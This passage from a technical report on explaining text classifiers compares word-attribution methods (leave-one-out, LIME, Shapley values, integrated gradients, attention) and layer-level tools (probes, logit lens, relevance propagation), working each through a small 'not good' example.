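Word scores can't be checked against known correct answers either. In the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, 32 of the 50 papers evaluated their explanations only informally or not at all. In the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. But someone who sees a score for "bad" knows what "bad" is and has only the score to doubt, while for a hidden feature, the name it was given may also be wrong.

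### Cost, access and attention

Hidden features also go unexplained because there are so many of them. BERT's base version has 9,216 coordinates for every token across its 12 layers. Looking for learned features instead makes the list longer. Kerrigan and colleagues turned the 768 coordinates at a single layer into 6,144 features. At five minutes per feature, a person would need 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to look at them all. Doing the same for all 12 layers would take about three years.

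Nobody inspects every hidden feature. Software can rank features by how strongly they correlate with particular predictions or errors, and a language model can suggest names for them. Computing time is a smaller problem. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining transformers, estimates that word scores take seconds and a small search for concepts takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Large SAEs can take hours.

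Outsiders, such as the customers of a moderation service, can't use methods that read hidden states. The need for access also affects which methods researchers compare. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 29 methods but tested only tools that need no access to a model's internals, because those work on any classifier and are easier to compare. Their results therefore don't help in choosing between methods for explaining layers.

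But lack of access can't be why so much research explained predictions by input words. In Calderon and Reichart's count, 85% of language processing papers used methods that depend on the particular model or need access to it. Convenience probably matters more to practitioners. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Satisfaction doesn't seem to be the reason people stay with familiar methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts from companies and universities for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used.

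Researchers also turned from classifiers to large language models during the period when SAEs became popular. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) used classification for their examples because most explanation methods applied to it. According to Calderon and Reichart, the share of explanation papers in language processing that used large language models then rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 67% in 2024. Most of the tools for SAEs were built around text generators.

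Those tools don't fit classifiers very well. They can show what activates a feature, but Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the tools don't help the user find the features that matter for a label, or show how a feature relates to the model's predictions. They also tend to analyse the hidden state at every token, because a generator makes a prediction at each one. BERT computes its label from the extra token in front of the text, so Poché and colleagues recommend using only that token's hidden state for classification. Le Bail and colleagues do this, while Kerrigan and colleagues use every token, which makes it easier to see which words activate a feature. Adapting the tools to classifiers is ordinary engineering work and doesn't require solving superposition.

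## Scoring the words of the input

One way to explain a prediction is to give each word of the text a score, called an attribution, that measures how much the word contributed to the label. But different methods can give the same word in the same text scores with opposite signs, and a two-word review is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "not good" as positive or negative. Let $v$ be the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", so the label is "positive" when $v$ is above zero. The table gives invented outputs for the review and for each version with words missing.

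| Text | $v$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (no words) | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −1 | 27% |
| "good" | +2 | 88% |
| "not good" | −2 | 12% |

The classifier gets the negation right. The only difficulty is how to divide the −2 between the two words.

### Leaving out one word

The simplest method is to delete a word, run the classifier again and see how far the output moves. If $N$ is the full set of words, the score of word $i$ is

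$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For "not" this gives −2 − 2 = −4, and for "good" it gives −2 − (−1) = −1, so both words count towards "negative". The method takes one run per word plus one for the full text, or 23 runs for the 22-token review of the electronic product. It requires the model's output scores but no access to the model's interior. If a service returns only a label, most single deletions will appear to have no effect.

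Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of this method on film reviews. They measured how each deletion changed the log-probability of the *correct* label, so a negative score marks a word that misled the classifier. "Bonehead" had a negative score in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", as did "revelatory" in a review that called the film flat but praised one performance. The negative scores pointed to types of sentence the classifier handled badly, such as those that give praise and then withdraw it.

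Leave-one-out underrates evidence that appears more than once in the text, as do the tests of single hidden units. Li and colleagues also trained a program to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This avoids the problem but takes much more computation.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes words in random groups. It runs the classifier on thousands of these damaged copies and then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words present:

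$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted weights $\phi_i$ are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$f(z)$ is the classifier's output, normally a probability, on a damaged copy $z$. $D$ is the copy's distance from the original text $x$. Copies that keep most of the words count more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ limits how many words can have a score, to keep the explanation short.

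Two words allow only four copies. Suppose the full review has weight 1, each single word 0.8 and the empty text 0.1. With $v$ as the output and no limit on the number of words, the best fit is

$$g = 2.22 - 3.5\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.5\,z_{\text{good}}.$$

This model gives −1.78 for the full review, which is close to the true −2, but 2.22 for the empty text, where the classifier's output is 0. No linear model can match all four values, because "good" adds 2 when it stands alone and subtracts 1 when "not" is present. If all four copies had equal weight, the scores would be −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", so the sign of the score for "good" depends on $\sigma$.

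Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the damaged copies and showing the user the result. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tool based on LIME, demonstrates this on a post about kidney stones. The linear model's labels matched the classifier's on about 99% of the copies, with closer copies counting more. The tutorial then uses an artificial classifier whose label depends on the word "medication" and on whether the text has an odd number of characters. LIME identified "medication" but could not represent whether the character count was odd, and agreement fell to 79%.

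A good fit is weaker evidence for an explanation than a bad fit is against it. The tutorial also applies the tool to a classifier that reads fragments of words. The tool deleted only whole words, so it could not have shown that the classifier uses fragments, yet its linear model still matched the classifier on 92% of the copies.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but for many copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation, which is also eli5's default. Roitman estimates that a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per input, so running 5,000 copies one after another would take between 50 seconds and about 6 minutes. Processing them in batches is faster.

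### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them popular for explaining classifiers, under the name SHAP. The method starts with an empty text, adds one word at a time, and records how much each word changes the output. The order in which words are added varies, but each word always goes into its original place.

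If "not" arrives first, it changes $v$ from 0 to −1, and "good" then changes it from −1 to −2. If "good" arrives first, it adds 2, and "not" then subtracts 4. Averaging the two orders gives "not" −2.5 and "good" +0.5. For a text of $n$ words the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding word $i$ to the words in $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those words come before $i$ in a random order.

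The two scores add up to −2, which is the difference between the full review and the empty text. Leave-one-out scores don't generally have this property, and here they add up to −5. Lundberg and Lee combine it with two other requirements. Missing words must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet all three. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, but the same kind of regression does if each incomplete copy with $|z|$ of the $n$ words has the weight

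$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

and the fit is exact for the full text and the empty one. This version is called KernelSHAP.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 4.2 million runs for the 22-token review. The values are usually estimated by averaging over a random sample of orders instead, and 100 orders take about 2,100 runs for this review. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reports that in tests on decision trees, regression gave much more accurate estimates than sampling orders. Like LIME, both estimation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

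### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can get word scores with much less computation by using gradients. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number in a word's embedding changes. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass give the gradients for all the words at once.

A word has as many gradient values as its embedding has coordinates, so they have to be combined. The plain gradient method often uses the length of the gradient vector as the word's score. This measures how sensitive the output is to the word, but it has no sign and can't show which label the word supports. *Gradient times input* does have a sign. It multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the products:

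$$\sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

The result estimates how much the word's embedding adds to the output compared with an embedding of zeros, assuming that the output changes at a constant rate between the two.

To apply this to "not good", we need values of $v$ for words that are only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions to which we have scaled the embeddings of "not" and "good", and suppose that

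$$v(a,b) = -a + 2b - 3ab,$$

which matches all four values in the table. The rates of change are $-1-3b$ for "not" and $2-3a$ for "good". With both words at full strength they are −4 and −1, the same as the leave-one-out scores. The two methods agree because this $v$ changes at a constant rate when only one word fades, which isn't generally true of a real network.

Gradients can miss an important word when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raised the output to 1. Similarly, when a classifier gives a label a probability of 99.9%, the gradients of that probability can be tiny even for the words that made it so high.

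Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline $x'$, which for text is usually a set of all-zero embeddings, to the real input $x$. For each coordinate $j$ of the input the score is

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial v\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,$$

and a word's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the example both words fade in together, so $a=b=\alpha$. Averaging $-1-3\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives −2.5 for "not", and averaging $2-3\alpha$ gives +0.5 for "good". The scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

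In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. Too few steps can even give a word the wrong sign:

| Steps | "not" | "good" | Total (should be −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as gradient times input) | −4.00 | −1.00 | −5.00 |
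| 2 | −3.25 | −0.25 | −3.50 |
| 20 | −2.58 | +0.43 | −2.15 |
| 300 | −2.51 | +0.50 | −2.01 |

Completeness makes such errors easy to detect, because the user can compare the total with the actual change in output and add steps if they differ. But it doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers to the other is somewhat subjective.

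They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four corrected sets of conditions, but a user still has to decide whether those conditions are the right ones.

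### Why the methods disagree about "good"

Alone, "not" contributes −1 and "good" contributes +2. These add up to +1, but the classifier returns −2 for the two words together. The difference of −3 is the *interaction* between the words, which neither produces alone. Each method adds some share of it to each word's own contribution.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Share of the −3 added to each word | What the score measures | Passes for 22 tokens | Access |
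|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −1 | All | Effect of deleting the word from this text | 23 | Output scores |
| LIME (weights as above) | −3.5 | −0.5 | Five-sixths | Slope of a linear fit to similar texts | About 5,000 | Output scores |
| Shapley values | −2.5 | +0.5 | Half | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders | About 2,100 for 100 orders | Output scores |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −1 | All | Effect of fading the word out, at the initial rate | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights |
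| Integrated gradients | −2.5 | +0.5 | Half | Effect of the word as the whole text fades in | 20–300 forward and backward | Weights |

All these scores correctly describe the same classifier, but they have different uses. Someone appealing a decision wants to know what would have happened without a word, and leave-one-out measures that directly. Without "good", the review would have scored −1 instead of −2. Someone who wants to divide the whole output among the words needs scores that add up, such as Shapley values. A reader who confuses the two kinds of score might see +0.5 for "good" and conclude that deleting it would make the result more negative, when it would actually make the result less negative.

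Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from cases like this that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both define a missing feature the same way and make the same comparison. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the methods' definitions.

### Choices that change the scores

Even a single method can give different scores, depending on what its user decides about the following matters.

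A program can represent a missing word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask or padding token, setting its embedding to zero, or substituting random words from other texts and averaging the results. Deleting a word moves the later words forward. A mask token keeps them in place, but fine-tuning may not have included any mask tokens. An all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, though Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

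All of these produce texts that nobody would write, and a classifier's output on them may be erratic. An alternative is to average over natural texts that contain the remaining words. But then a word that the classifier ignores can still get a score, because its presence makes other words more likely. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers disagree about which definition to prefer.

The baseline can also be another review. If we compare "not good" with "good", "not" gets −4 and "good" gets 0, because the reviews differ only in "not". To explain the prediction by itself, we should use a neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend first checking the classifier's output for the baseline, since some classifiers assign a confident label even to an empty text.

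**Units of text** A tokeniser that splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't" lets a method delete half of the word. With integrated gradients, the scores of the pieces can be added up and the method stays complete, but the leave-one-out scores of two pieces don't generally add up to the effect of deleting both. In its original form, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, so it can't distinguish a "good" in the first sentence from one in the last. Smaller units need more computation. When eli5 worked with single characters, its linear model matched the classifier on only 56% of 5,000 damaged copies. With 50,000 copies it matched on 86%, but explaining one text took longer than training the classifier.

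**How many samples to use.** The score of "good" is +0.5, but a single random order gives either +2 or −1. Averaging over 10 random orders leaves a typical error of 0.47, nearly as large as the score itself, and averaging over 100 leaves 0.15. Repeating the calculation with a different random sample shows whether a score is stable enough to report.

**Which output to explain.** Suppose "not good" is part of a longer review whose other words always stay in place and add 2 to $v$. In logits, the Shapley value of "good" is still +0.5. In probabilities, adding "good" first raises the chance of "positive" from 88% to 98%, and adding it after "not" lowers it from 73% to 50%, so the average is −6.5 percentage points. The sign changes because a probability already close to 100% has little room to rise. With more than two classes, one must also choose between explaining the logit of one class and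 the difference between two. A word that raises the logits of all four news topics equally gets a large score for each topic, although it has no effect on the label.

A user can interpret a list of word scores only if these choices are reported with it. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Scoring phrases as well as words

An explanation can show the interaction between words instead of dividing it among them. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) does this with a method called HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and splits it in two where the parts interact least. It then splits one of the pieces in the same way, and repeats this until only single words are left, so words that interact strongly stay together longest.

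The interaction between two neighbouring pieces $j_1$ and $j_2$, when the pieces in $S$ are also present, is

$$v(S \cup \{j_1, j_2\}) - v(S \cup \{j_1\}) - v(S \cup \{j_2\}) + v(S).$$

For "not good" with nothing else present, this value is −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3. HEDGE averages the value over different sets $S$, considering only nearby pieces to save time. It then scores every piece by running the classifier on that piece alone. In the example, the phrase gets −2, "not" gets −1 and "good" gets +2. From these three scores, a reader can tell that the classifier treats "good" as praise and that "not" reverses it.

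The method can also show how two classifiers differ. On a favourable film review containing "not a bad", BERT treated the phrase as a unit and gave the right label. An LSTM did not connect the words, and "bad" pushed it towards "negative". Chen and colleagues also took each review's most important phrase and scattered its words through the text. On short reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for its original label by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the LSTM and a CNN. BERT seems to depend more on words being next to each other, so a list of single words probably leaves out more of BERT's behaviour than of the other two models'.

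In a small test, nine people saw 100 film reviews together with the word or phrase that each method had ranked highest, and tried to guess the LSTM's label from it. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 82% with leave-one-out. They could also read the whole review, which may have influenced some of their guesses. A full hierarchy would be much more to read for one prediction than a single word or short phrase. For the 22-token review, it would have 21 cuts and many more scores.

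### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made word scores. Many pre-transformer classifiers had one attention layer on top of a network that read the text in order. This layer gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the classifier computed the label from the weighted average of the words' hidden states. Anyone with access to the model could display the weights without extra computation.

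In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

For example, in the phrase "not good", the network's hidden state at "good" may already include the effect of "not". Suppose the output layer would give −2 for each word's hidden state on its own. The weighted average is then −2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. A high weight on "good" would show that the classifier used the hidden state at "good", but the information in that state could have come from "not".

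Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for each text independently of the network that computes them, without showing that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be the only one possible. These objections counter the claim that attention can never explain a prediction, but they give no reason to trust the weights in a particular case.

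Later experiments tested that more directly. Serrano and Smith removed words and observed how soon the label changed. They found that ranking the words by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking them by attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). Attention weights are even harder to use in transformers. BERT's base version, for example, has 144 heads, each with its own set of weights for every token. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments in which Michel and colleagues switched off heads one at a time. Most heads mattered little, and those with the highest average weights weren't necessarily the most important.

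Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention provides a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that an intervention then has to test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes roughly this approach with a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It treats the sentences with the highest attention as a possible explanation and checks how the prediction changes without them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says it is still contested whether attention explains a model's predictions, though it notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers, the kind of model this report covers.

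The practical argument against attention weights is stronger than the theoretical one. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods are designed specifically to score inputs. Anyone who can read the attention weights can usually also compute gradients with one backward pass. Attention weights may not even persuade users. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts used them while sorting research articles by study design and didn't find them particularly helpful, although the classifier was accurate.

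### What a list of words leaves out

A classifier can respond to cues other than individual words. The artificial classifier in the eli5 tutorial responded to text length, and a real one might respond to word order or a missing greeting. A list of word scores has no entry for these cues, so their influence either doesn't appear or ends up in the scores of words that had little to do with it.

Even when a word is the right cue, its score doesn't show why it counted. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a CNN that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The words "how many" sensibly supported "number". But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than another player, "charles" supported "yes/no". Perhaps most of the training questions about people called Charles were yes/no questions, or perhaps the name's embedding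 resembled that of a more useful word. More varied training questions might remove the first cause but not the second. The score is the same in both cases, so a developer has to examine the training data or the inside of the model to tell them apart.

A list of scores also doesn't give a general rule. *Anchors*, a later method from the inventors of LIME, comes closer. Sarpong and Commey describe it as searching for a condition, such as the presence of certain words, under which the label almost always stays the same. But the method tests the condition on variations of a text, and the condition doesn't describe how the classifier combines the words.

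A leave-one-out score of −4 for "not" in "not good" could come from several rules. The classifier might reverse the sentiment of the next word, lower the score of any review that contains "not", or lower it only for the exact phrase "not good". In "not bad", "not" would count towards "positive" under the first rule, count towards "negative" under the second, and have no effect under the third.

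## Following the decision through the layers

Someone with a classifier's weights can look at the layers between the words and the label to find out which rule it applies to "not". The four main ways to do this answer different questions.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Probes | What information does this layer hold? |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | At which layer does the label become visible? |
| Relevance propagation | How much of the final score came from each earlier unit? |
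| Ablation, patching | Does the prediction change if this part changes? |

The answers to these questions are easy to confuse. Only ablation and patching change anything inside the model, so only they directly test what a prediction depends on.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. To test whether layer 5 of a sentiment classifier encodes negation, a researcher collects texts with and without negation, runs them through the classifier, saves the hidden states at layer 5, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. The sentiment classifier's weights stay fixed. If the probe classifies new texts accurately, layer 5 holds information about negation in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

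Early research used probes to map BERT's layers. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues found parts of speech in the early layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in the later ones, and Jawahar and colleagues described a similar progression. Some newer results fit this order less neatly. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), probes distinguishing four types of sentence construction had near-chance accuracy at layer 1 but above 90% from layer 2 onward. High probe accuracy doesn't show which of those eleven layers, if any, use the information.

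Fine-tuning leaves most of this information in place. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, trained BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another, then probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information. No probe's score fell by more than 2.2 points, and most of the changes to the hidden states were in the top layers. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

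A probe can also score well because of what the probe itself has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The *control task* replaced these with random tags, one for each word in the vocabulary, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

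| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, and it can memorise nearly any tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The layer that looks best can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or by selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

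Low selectivity can also come from the layer being probed, because a probe can learn random tags only if it can recognise each word from its hidden state, and some layers make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore argues against attributing accuracy on the control task to the probe alone. A comparison with an untrained network is a useful second check. When Merchant and colleagues probed a BERT with random weights for parts of speech, they still got an F1 score of about 84 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for the pretrained model.

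### Information that the classifier doesn't use

Suppose the last hidden state of a sentiment classifier has two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for the length of the review, and the output layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe could read the length perfectly, even though the length has no effect on the label.

Something like this happens in real classifiers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also used the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained LSTMs and simpler networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe then had to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors. For one LSTM, the probe was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the same network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.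 Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, the probe's accuracy on a comparable LSTM fell from 78% to 63%. BERT gets far more pretraining, so a probe that succeeds on a fine-tuned BERT may mostly be detecting what the model learned from books and Wikipedia.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into a test of use. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, then removed the direction $u$ that it relied on from every hidden state:

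$$h' = h - \langle h, u\rangle\, u,$$

where $u$ has length one. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. If the model needs the property, its own task should now suffer. Removing directions does some damage whatever they represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

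The table shows results for BERT's last layer. The model's task was to predict each word of a text, with the word itself visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
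| Where phrases begin | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find where phrases begin fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, though six is a small sample. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last. A result for one layer and one task therefore can't show that a model never uses a property.

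### Reading the label before the last layer

The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for language models, where it produces a guess at the next word. For a classifier like BERT, one can apply it to the state of the extra token in front of the text:

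$$\text{logits}_\ell = W h_\ell + b.$$

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this version to an image classifier to find the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. For the review "not good", a text classifier might rank "positive" higher at layer 4 and "negative" higher from layer 8 onward, which would suggest that "good" affects the prediction before "not" does.

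The method assumes that earlier layers store information in the format that the output layer expects. Suppose layer 6 stores sentiment in coordinate 1, and layer 9 copies it to coordinate 2, the only one that the output layer reads. The logit lens would then give 50% at layer 6, although a probe could already find the sentiment there. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a possible case in a classifier of particle collisions. The logit lens showed almost no difference between the two classes in the first four layers, then a sharp separation in the next block. The network may first distinguish the classes in that block, or the earlier layers may already hold the evidence in a different format.

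The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell) + b.$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, $A_6$ would learn to move the sentiment from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2. But like a probe, a trained translation can use information that the later layers ignore. Even a clear reading from either lens is only correlational evidence, as Barez and colleagues stress for the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite an answer that ranks first at layer 10.

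In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to four fine-tuned language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B. They trained the models to classify the sentiment of film and business reviews, among other tasks. Labels read from the early layers were less accurate than labels read from the later ones, and fine-tuning improved mainly the later layers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning adds task information to the layers. But fine-tuning may instead convert information that was already there into a format that the output layer can read, and the logit lens can't distinguish between these two explanations.

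The last layer of a classifier may also discard information. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced single words in the input to a fine-tuned BERT, choosing the replacements that changed the embeddings least. The effect on the hidden states grew from layer to layer and then shrank in the last one. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning turns the last layer into part of the classifier, so it removes differences that don't affect the label.

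### Dividing the score among earlier units

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score of one class and works backwards, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the words. If unit $i$ has the value $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. It then receives the same fraction of $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

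$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to CNNs that classify texts. It shares out the bias as well, and adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. At the max-pooling step, the phrase that activates a filter most strongly receives all of that filter's relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

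In the small network that read the unhappy review, the logit for "negative" was 2.16. Filter A ("did n't work") contributed 2.40 to it, filter B ("a bad product") 1.20 and filter C ("work overall a") −1.44. The three words in A's phrase had contributed 1.21, 0.97 and 2.65 to the filter's value of 4.83, so LRP divides the 2.40 in the same proportions, giving 0.60 to "did", 0.48 to "n't" and 1.32 to "work". C's value was 3.59, with 4.05 from "overall" and −0.46 from the other two words together. "Overall" therefore receives −1.62, and the other two share +0.18. "Work" is in both phrases, so its final score is the sum of its shares from A and C.

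Adding up such scores over many texts gives a rough global explanation. Arras and colleagues sorted posts from internet discussion groups into 20 topics and listed the words with the highest relevance for each. The list for space exploration begins with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". Some high-ranking words never occurred in the training posts, and the CNN recognised them only because their pretrained embeddings resembled those of words that did. *FIND* also uses LRP to connect hidden features with the words that activate them.

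Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, noticed that the fractions in the LRP rule can have the wrong sign. Suppose four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1 to an output unit, for a sum of −1.

| Contribution | Divided by the sum (−1) | Divided by the sum of absolute values (7) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +3 | −0.43 |
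| 2 | −2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.14 |

The input that lowered the score most has the highest fraction, +3, and the input that raised it most has the lowest. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze therefore divide by the sum of absolute values, which keeps every sign correct.

Whether the original rule gives the right sign depends on where the propagation starts. Arras and colleagues start from the raw class score, which is −1 here, so the most harmful input receives 3 × (−1) = −3, and the sign is correct. Starting from a probability can give the wrong sign, because a probability is never negative. If this output unit turns its sum of −1 into a probability of 27%, the same input receives 3 × 0.27 = +0.81.

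Dividing by absolute values makes the new fractions add up to −0.14 instead of 1, so the word scores no longer add up to the output, and a unit whose inputs nearly cancel passes on very little relevance. There is little evidence for the correction. On one misclassified review, it gave word scores close to LIME's, while the original rule gave some words the opposite sign. But LIME isn't a reliable reference. It gave a small score to "can" in "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one", although no filter had selected that word. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze treat this as an error by LIME, but deleting "can" also brings "grandmother" and "make" together, which may create a phrase that a filter does select.

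### Sufficient and necessary phrases

A long list of relevance scores can be hard to use, so Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze reduce it to the phrases that decide the label. They consider only phrases that support the predicted class, and they silence a phrase by setting the pooled values of all the filters that selected it to zero. A group of supporting phrases is a *sufficient set* if the label stays the same when all the other supporting phrases are silenced. A phrase is *necessary* if silencing it changes the label.

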